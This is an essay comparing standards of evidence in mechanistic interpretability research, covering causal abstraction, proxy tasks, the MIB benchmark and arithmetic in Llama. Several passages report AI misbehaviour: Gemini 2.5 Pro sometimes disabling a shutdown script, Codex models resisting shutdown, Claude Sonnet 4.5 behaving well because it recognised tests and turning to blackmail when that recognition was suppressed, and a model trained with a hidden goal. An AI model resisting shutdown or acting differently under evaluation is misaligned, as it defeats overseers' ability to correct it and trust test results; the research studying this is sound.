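Geiger also distinguished interchange interventions from steering, in which researchers add or subtract a fixed vector in the activations to push the model towards a certain behaviour. Unlike a value copied from another run, a steered activation may be one no input would produce, so its effect is weaker evidence of what the network normally does.

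Last, he asked for benchmarks, so that researchers could tell what success looks like and whether their methods were improving. Researchers would still have to judge what a score means, because with flexible alignment maps, IIA can reach 100% on an untrained model that can't do the task.

Potts has also written about scepticism, but mainly other people's scepticism about interpretability research. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) describes a field that is progressing fast but whose members are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. He wrote the essay for a meeting of academic and industry researchers organised by Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company. He also wrote a song about an imaginary feud between advocates of sparse autoencoders and advocates of causal methods. In his notes to it, *Methodological disaster zone*,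 he comments on how much interpretability researchers fret about methods and minor setbacks.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

More detailed rules come from a neighbouring field, causal representation learning, which studies when data are sufficient to recover the causes behind them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, don't demand causal evidence for every claim. They ask researchers to claim only as much as their evidence supports, and they use three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, to sort both claims and evidence. Their example is a model that refuses some requests:

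- Association: a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes it.
- Intervention: changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows the effect of that change on the tested prompts, but not that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change will work against new jailbreaks.
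- Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model gave harmful help, a particular change would have made it refuse. This covers that single run, and extending it to other prompts takes further assumptions.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for many claims about networks. A researcher can run the same prompt twice, once with an activation changed and once without, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Counterfactual claims are harder to verify when nobody has tried the change, or when researchers disagree about which other activations should stay fixed.

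They also ask whether the evidence rules out other explanations, since more than one can fit the same observations. To distinguish between two hypotheses about the adding network, researchers needed a pair of inputs for which the hypotheses predicted different results.

Accurate reconstruction, a common check on sparse autoencoders, doesn't show that each feature represents a single thing. Suppose an activation combines speech at strength 3 with music at strength 1. One autoencoder stores the two strengths, 3 and 1. Another stores their sum and difference, 4 and 2, and recovers the strengths as (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but neither number in the second autoencoder represents speech or music alone. Training also rewards autoencoders for using few features at a time, which narrows the possible sets of features but doesn't guarantee a unique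 one. Another common check, whether a written description of a feature predicts when it will be active, can give high scores even on random structure.

Patching raises a similar problem, because unpatched components, like the backup heads in the names task, could produce the same effect. Joshi and colleagues recommend using patching both to restore the behaviour and to break it, as Heimersheim and Nanda had. They would accept steering as evidence that a vector gives researchers control over honesty, for example, but not that the model has an honesty variable. To support the second claim, researchers would need to show that the vector works on other kinds of input, affects little else, and combines predictably with the rest of the computation.

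To see how often researchers overclaim, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports, though that count depends on how one interprets the verbs. For instance, they treated "encodes" as a possible counterfactual claim, while many researchers use it loosely for anything a probe can detect. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's immature vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

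### Nanda's team turns to proxy tasks

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks and wanted to measure progress by success on practical tasks instead. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had once seen a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" but now saw a high chance that it would be a medium one.

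The team first chooses a goal that matters for making future AI safe, which it calls a North Star. It then looks for a proxy task, which researchers can measure on today's models to track progress towards the goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. A proxy is good if success on it would change researchers' minds about whether they were getting closer to the goal.

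The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. For much of 2024, the team tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with few features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year. The reconstruction error went down, but nobody knew what a lower error meant or how low it had to go before the features were useful.

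The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Simple methods also did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. But autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. In one contest, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. A team with a sparse autoencoder won.

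Google DeepMind praises the contest but notes that a small fraction of the documents in the teams' dataset were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. A real hidden goal might not come with such documents.

When researchers want to understand something, the proxy task can be a prediction. For example, if they think a single direction in activation space controls refusals, they can predict that removing it will make the model answer harmful requests. Google DeepMind wants predictions to be about more than interpretability concepts. It considers "steering with this vector increases blackmail" better evidence than "this feature has an effect, and the examples that activate it suggest it represents being tested".

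Researchers who propose a new method have to compare it with simple ones, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). They can still explore freely, but Google DeepMind suggests stopping after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and looking for a proxy task that confirms what they have found. They can choose the task after exploring. If they can't find one, they should extend the deadline at most once and then move on.

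The team no longer believes that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous. It cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a series of maths problems, learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

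This is causal evidence, although the researchers changed the prompt rather than an activation. It supports the explanation that the instructions were unclear. But a model that preferred to finish its task, and stopped only when explicitly ordered to, would have behaved the same way. Another organisation, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

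Google DeepMind also holds projects on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because the quirks of such small models may not carry over to larger ones. It gives GPT-2 Small as an example, and much of the evidence the two communities have argued about, including the names circuit, comes from that model.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic does similar work without following these rules. The team finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and continued for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually found a direction associated with the model's assistant persona, and could then test whether strengthening it would make the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can work this way because it has good judgement and early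 access to new models, where there is plenty left to discover.

### Objections to the proxy-task standard

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that asking how research will pay off steers people away from important science. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and that its members disagree about how much of it to do. It still favours a shift towards practical work because it thinks too many researchers already prefer undirected research.

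A third commenter, who had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years, called the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. A fourth defended the new standard with Thomas Kuhn's remark that paradigms win by solving problems practitioners consider acute. Olah's team had cited Kuhn in 2020 to explain why the field had no agreed standard.

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal that Nanda's team gave up. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, thinks researchers are making plenty of progress towards simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits. He also argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A commenter on the piece asked what full understanding would mean, since AI systems inherit much of the world's detail and no person could hold all of it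 in mind. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position and agrees with the pragmatists that research has to be grounded in actual behaviour and data.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Google DeepMind itself gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now." Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and miss every strategic deception.

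They disagree about the remedy. Google DeepMind tells researchers to keep asking how the proxy could mislead them, and to test on different data. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state in advance which assumptions would make success carry over. They say researchers could then predict failures such as that of autoencoder-based classifiers on unfamiliar inputs. But others had already found that failure, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework still needs to be tested on future cases.

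### The standards compared

| | Nanda's advice to researchers | Causal-abstraction researchers | Joshi and colleagues | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the hypothesis be explicit? | Yes, once testing starts, along with rivals | Yes, as a causal model | Yes, as a precise quantity to estimate | A testable prediction is enough |
| Must the evidence be causal? | No, but it is a strong form of rigor | Yes | Only if the claim is | No |
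| Must the explanation run from input to output? | No | Some say so, but many tests cover one variable | Only if the claim does | No, partial understanding is enough |
| What baseline is required? | Simple methods and boring explanations | No fixed rule; some use random rotations or untrained networks | Other explanations that fit the evidence | The simplest methods that might work |
| When may one stop? | After serious attempts to refute it fail | At exact agreement in theory; no agreed threshold in practice | When the evidence leaves only one answer to the question | When a proxy task confirms it, or time runs out |

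### One result under four standards

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how these standards differ in practice. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, and the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. The team's explanation was that the model had behaved well because it recognised the tests.

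Google DeepMind counts this as a success because a very simple method partly repaired an evaluation that had stopped working. But it also mentions that the vector might contain something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but if it did, the original 0% could have been right, and even the practical conclusion would be wrong.

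However, it also reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't make it resort to blackmail. Those vectors may have suppressed only the remarks while the model still recognized the test, or the vector that led to blackmail may have had some other effect as well.

Following Nanda's advice, a researcher would look for a result that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the other. They could subtract the same vector in situations the model already takes to be real. If subtracting it only stops the model from recognising tests, little should change, but if it directly causes misbehaviour, the rate of misbehaviour should rise there too. The situations would have to tempt the model without looking like tests, and Google DeepMind says such data are very difficult to construct.

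Under the rules of Joshi and colleagues, the experiment supports the claim that subtracting this vector raises the rate of misbehaviour on these tests. It doesn't yet show that the vector is the variable the model itself uses to represent that it is being tested.

A causal-abstraction researcher would want a high-level model that includes that variable. They would swap the variable's value between real inputs, instead of subtracting a fixed vector, and check whether the high-level model predicts what Sonnet 4.5 does after each swap. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved only about 8% of the time even with the vector removed, so a high-level model with only this variable could at best predict how often Sonnet misbehaves, not what it will do on a particular prompt.

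## What the two communities now share and what divides them

The two communities require different evidence for a claim, but they increasingly test their methods on the same tasks. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), has one track for each community's main question. Entrants in the first track look for the circuit that produces a behaviour, and those in the second look for where a model stores a variable from a stated algorithm.

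The benchmark covers four open models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, which is about 70 times as large. The team also trained a small transformer to contain a known circuit for the names task. The other tasks are two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, and the second track adds questions about cities. GPT-2 Small answers 92% of the names examples correctly but no more than 10% of the examples in any other task, so researchers can use it only for the names task.

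### A common standard for circuits

Earlier circuit scores depended on the choice of corrupted prompts, metric and ablation method. Mueller and colleagues hold all three constant, so the test is at least the same for competing methods. They also score circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them. At each size, a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit has the same logit difference as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every component ablated.

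They then calculate two scores across all the circuit sizes. One rises with faithfulness, so a circuit gains by leaving out components that hurt the right answer. The other measures how far faithfulness is from 1 in either direction. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 beats a perfect match on the first score and does worse on the second. The scores separate two goals that earlier papers had often confused, finding the components that help with a task and explaining what the model does.

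The best method overall builds on attribution patching, a shortcut that Nanda proposed in 2023. Patching requires a separate run for each connection, so Nanda estimates the effects from slopes instead. Suppose an activation is 2 on one prompt and 5 on the other, and that near 2 the logit difference rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation. The estimated effect of changing the activation from 2 to 5 is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The estimate is wrong if the slope changes between 2 and 5, so Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Belinkov average the slope over several points between the two prompts. The method combines a circuits researcher's shortcut with a correction that Belinkov, who had complained about the circuits community in 2023, helped develop.

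On the names task, the average distance between its circuits and the full model was 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the model, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. It did worse on the hardest science questions, where the distance for Llama was 0.22.

Exact patching, which attribution patching only approximates, did surprisingly badly in some tests. In the transformer with the known circuit, attribution methods for connections ranked a real connection above an irrelevant one between 71% and 81% of the time, while exact patching did so only 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. They also point out that the effect of cutting one connection may not predict the effect of cutting many together, though attribution methods have that weakness too.

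The ranking partly reflects the choice of test. Circuits found by swapping in activations from other prompts scored better than circuits found using averages, as expected when the test itself uses swaps.

### DAS, plain neurons and sparse autoencoders

The second track usually uses IIA as its score. For multiple-choice questions, the high-level model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base question has options A to D and the fourth is right, while the source question has options W to Z and the second is right. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, the second letter of the base question. Swapping in the source's letter should make it answer X.

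Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to swap. DAS learns directions that fit the high-level variable. Three other methods start with units chosen without using that variable, then learn which of them to swap. The units are neurons (here, the individual numbers in an activation vector), SAE features, or principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). The simplest method swaps the whole vector. The table shows the average IIA across layers for Llama-3.1-8B.

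| Method | Answer's position | City's country | City's continent | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% | 58% | 75% | 54% |
| Plain neurons | 66% | 53% | 68% | 47% |
| SAE features | 58% | 50% | 64% | 38% |
| Principal components | 53% | 48% | 62% | 37% |
| Whole vector | 46% | 47% | 53% | 35% |

For the cities, half of the swaps should change the answer and half shouldn't, so a method that changes every answer or none of them can't do well.

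DAS had an advantage because it used the high-level model to construct its directions. SAE features did no better than plain neurons, which is a fairer comparison because the same program selected from both. But this track covers only variables that researchers already know to look for. Google DeepMind had found SAEs more useful for discovering things nobody had thought of, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

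The results for addition are weak with every method. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so a 1 carries and the answer is 42. Nothing carries in 30 + 47. If a model stores whether a 1 carries, copying that value from the second sum into the first should make it answer 32. The success rate was no better than chance for Gemma-2 and only slightly better for Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no variable for the carry, or may store it in a non-linear form.

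Wang and colleagues found that, on the names task, the S-inhibition heads carry both the position and the identity of the repeated name. Mueller and colleagues turned this circuits result into a causal model that predicts GPT-2 Small's logit difference from those two variables. When they matched the variables with whole heads, position fitted best with three of the four heads and identity with the fourth. They got a better fit by using DAS to search for directions within the heads, but the causal model's predictions were still off by roughly 1.5, compared with a usual logit difference of about 3.6 on this task.

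### Later results on the benchmark

The BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark for an open competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report gains in both tracks, but only three teams entered the circuit track and one entered the other. Arad and Belinkov belonged to one of the circuit teams.

One team averaged the results of several circuit-finding methods. On the names task with GPT-2 Small, this raised the first score from 1.85 to 2.43, so the circuits favoured the right answer more than twice as strongly as the whole model did. Such circuits may be useful for finding helpful components, but they don't describe GPT-2. Another team removed connections whose effect changed sign from one sample to the next, and its circuits were often among the closest to the full model, though no method did best on both scores.

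In the second track, the team added non-linear steps to DAS and raised the average IIA for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. For the carried 1, its simpler method scored 53%, no better than ordinary DAS. Citing earlier results from Sutter and colleagues, Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear maps can find variables the model doesn't have, and they ask for more controls. The team's more flexible method may reduce this risk because it used its extra network only during training.

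*From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a newer method, MFA, that constructs its features without a high-level model. On the questions about cities, it scored 3 to 16 points higher than SAEs and principal components, and it beat plain neurons in five of six cases. So the poor result for SAEs doesn't show that all such methods will fail.

Researchers also use the benchmark to check methods they developed for other purposes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the circuit track to test a new attribution method, but notes that the benchmark's circuits consist of whole attention heads and blocks of neurons. The benchmark is therefore of limited use for testing methods that find circuits of single neurons.

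### Is everything causal abstraction?

Geiger and colleagues argue in their 2025 theory paper that patching, circuit analysis, causal scrubbing, SAEs and steering are all special cases of causal abstraction.

Causal-abstraction researchers translate the claim that the names circuit is enough for its task into a high-level model with only three variables: the prompt, a switch and the output. The switch is off when GPT-2 Small runs normally and on when researchers cut every connection outside the circuit. The output is GPT-2 Small's normal output when the switch is off and the recipient's name when it is on. If GPT-2 Small still produces the recipient's name whenever researchers make the cuts, the high-level model is correct and the circuit is enough for the task.

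The translation works, but it leaves out nearly everything interesting about the circuit. The three variables don't include the repeated name, position or name movers. Translating causal scrubbing loses even more. Its detailed graph only determines which activations to swap, so Geiger and colleagues translate the method into the same model with a switch, and the experiment no longer tests the graph.

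Geiger and colleagues also concede that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fits the theory exactly only if it reconstructs activations perfectly, which never happens in practice. Steering fits if researchers map the steering vectors themselves to changes in the high-level model. But Geiger and colleagues accept that an analysis based only on steering can show how to control a network without showing how it reasons. For example, if an activation has the same value on every input, swapping it between inputs would do nothing, while steering it might change the output.

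A researcher could accept all these translations and still not know which experiment to run next. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, which Geiger and Icard co-wrote, makes a similar point when it calls the usual workflow "largely evaluative rather than constructive". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) look at the field from the perspective of neuroscience and cognitive science. They count Geiger's recent work among "localized practices" and think researchers still lack a general logic for moving from findings to claims about mechanisms.

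However, the translations sometimes suggest a next step. A linear probe picks out directions in activation space, and the theory treats those directions as a hypothesis about where a variable is stored, which researchers can test with swaps. The theory also made the benchmark's second track possible. It treats SAEs, principal components and DAS as different ways of rewriting an activation before a swap, so researchers can compare them in one experiment. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) is similarly moderate, calling causal abstraction a useful framework for unifying intervention-based methods but saying that researchers can aim only for an approximate version with large models.

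### Adding six and August

Some recent work mixes the two approaches so thoroughly that it's hard to assign to either community. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Geiger and others at Goodfire, studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "What is six months after August?"

The team found that Llama works out the month six months after August by first adding 6 + 8 = 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and only later turning 14 into February. The obvious hypothesis had been that Llama would start at August and rotate by six months, because it represents the months as points on a circle and the small network that Nanda and colleagues had studied added numbers using rotations.

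They first used DAS to follow the variables through the model. Just before the neuron block in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months with more than 95% accuracy. Just after the block, this accuracy dropped sharply, and they could swap the answer instead. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs in that block.

They then swapped sums between different kinds of prompt. If Llama computes an ordinary sum, copying that sum from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February. At layer 18, this worked about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly on its own. They also copied sums from questions about months into addition prompts, so a question asking which month is six months after August should produce 14. More than 60% of these swaps gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, and none gave a month.

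The most useful comparison involved sums such as 3 and 15, which both lead to March. If Llama had already worked out the month by this point, the two sums should have had the same effect on an addition prompt. Instead, they produced different numbers, as the team's hypothesis predicted.

The team also looked at individual neurons, as circuits researchers would, and found that 28 neurons in that block, about 0.2% of the total, do the addition. Different groups track the sum in cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 and 10. A network that tracks a sum in several cycles at once may not need to carry a 1, which might be why other researchers couldn't find a carried 1 in the same model.

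### Tools, venues and people

The two communities mostly use different software for the same operations. Nanda built TransformerLens, Geiger's colleagues at Stanford built pyvene, and David Bau's group at Northeastern University built nnsight. All three let researchers read an activation, overwrite it and continue running the model, so a shared tool would be little evidence that the communities agree on anything else.

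By 2024, each community was publishing at the other's meetings. That year, Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy published their work on attribution patching at BlackboxNLP. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov presented their improvement to it at the mechanistic interpretability workshop that Geiger and Nanda had helped organise at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Publishing at each other's meetings makes it harder to overlook five years of relevant work.

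Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 survey of open problems brought together many of the same people, including Geiger and Nanda, along with Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who had helped develop causal scrubbing. The survey is better evidence of contact between the two communities than of shared standards, because people can co-author a list of open problems without agreeing on the solutions.

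The two communities also share employers and funders. By May 2026, Geiger was working at Goodfire alongside Thomas McGrath, another co-author of the survey. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, supported Geiger's theory paper and several people who worked on the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues thank Nanda and Potts for early advice.

### Complete explanations and useful parts

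Researchers still disagree about how much of a network an explanation should cover. The months task is a good argument for covering the whole path from input to output. Llama answers incorrectly when asked which month is twenty months after October. An explanation that stopped at the sum would predict the right answer, June, because the model usually gets the sum right. For month questions that Llama answered incorrectly, swaps into addition prompts still gave the correct sum 63% of the time. The mistake often comes later, when the model turns a number like 30 into a month.

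But the same result shows why an incomplete explanation can be enough. Someone who wants to fix these mistakes now knows to look at the later layers, without having to explain how Llama reads the question or stores the months. Proxy tasks give credit for this kind of progress, and requiring complete explanations could delay it for years.

This disagreement no longer matches the division between the two communities very closely. The benchmark's circuit track covers complete paths from input to output, while its causal-abstraction track covers one variable at a time.

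### What probes can establish

The months task illustrates the case against relying on probes alone. Probes find the circle of months at the word "August" in every layer Feucht and colleagues examined. But at the end of the prompt, where the addition happens, probes found no reliable circle for the answer until several layers later. A researcher who probed only at "August" could easily have concluded that Llama rotates around the circle.

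Hu and colleagues warn that an intervention can also be inconclusive, because it can disrupt parts other than its target. Temporarily silencing one brain region stops a zebra finch from singing, but after permanent damage to that region the bird recovers its song. The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small pose a similar problem.

The best argument for probes is that they take little compute and can find patterns worth testing. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to detect repeating patterns in Llama's activations on ordinary addition. They then used the probes' directions to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. The probes had not been trained on those tasks, so it's unlikely that they had merely picked up something peculiar to the addition prompts. However, the researchers had to make the patterns ten times as strong as usual, which they take as a sign that these features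 alone may not override the rest of the computation.

Few people on either side now seem to object to using probes in this way. The remaining disagreement is about when a researcher can stop after the probe, as Nanda's team did with its detector of harmful requests.

### Algorithms for frontier models

It's much less clear whether anyone can state an algorithm in advance for the largest reasoning models. The arithmetic results are discouraging. Adding two-digit numbers is one of the simplest useful tasks, and most people would have proposed that the model carries a 1, but researchers haven't found convincing evidence for a carry variable. The obvious hypothesis about months was wrong.

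Another obstacle is the amount of computation required. Exact patching of every connection was already too slow for Gemma-2, which has 2 billion parameters. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) warns that beyond 100 billion parameters, locating causes in fine detail takes too much computation to be practical. Reasoning models also write long chains of thought before they answer. A swap that changes one word can change everything the model writes afterwards, so predicting the final answer would require a hypothesis about the whole chain. Someone who only wants to know whether such a model behaves differently during tests may learn more by steering it or reading what it writes.

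The best reply is that researchers don't have to state the whole algorithm or get it right the first time. In Llama, they replaced a wrong guess about rotation with a better one about ordinary sums, which made predictions that could easily have failed. Geiger and colleagues also point out that every activation in a network can be measured and changed exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, an economy or a brain. They think claims about networks should therefore meet a higher standard.

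Researchers could begin with a single step in a long chain of thought, such as one addition, and predict only the next few words. That would be a fair test of whether the method scales, but it would not show how the model came to add those numbers.
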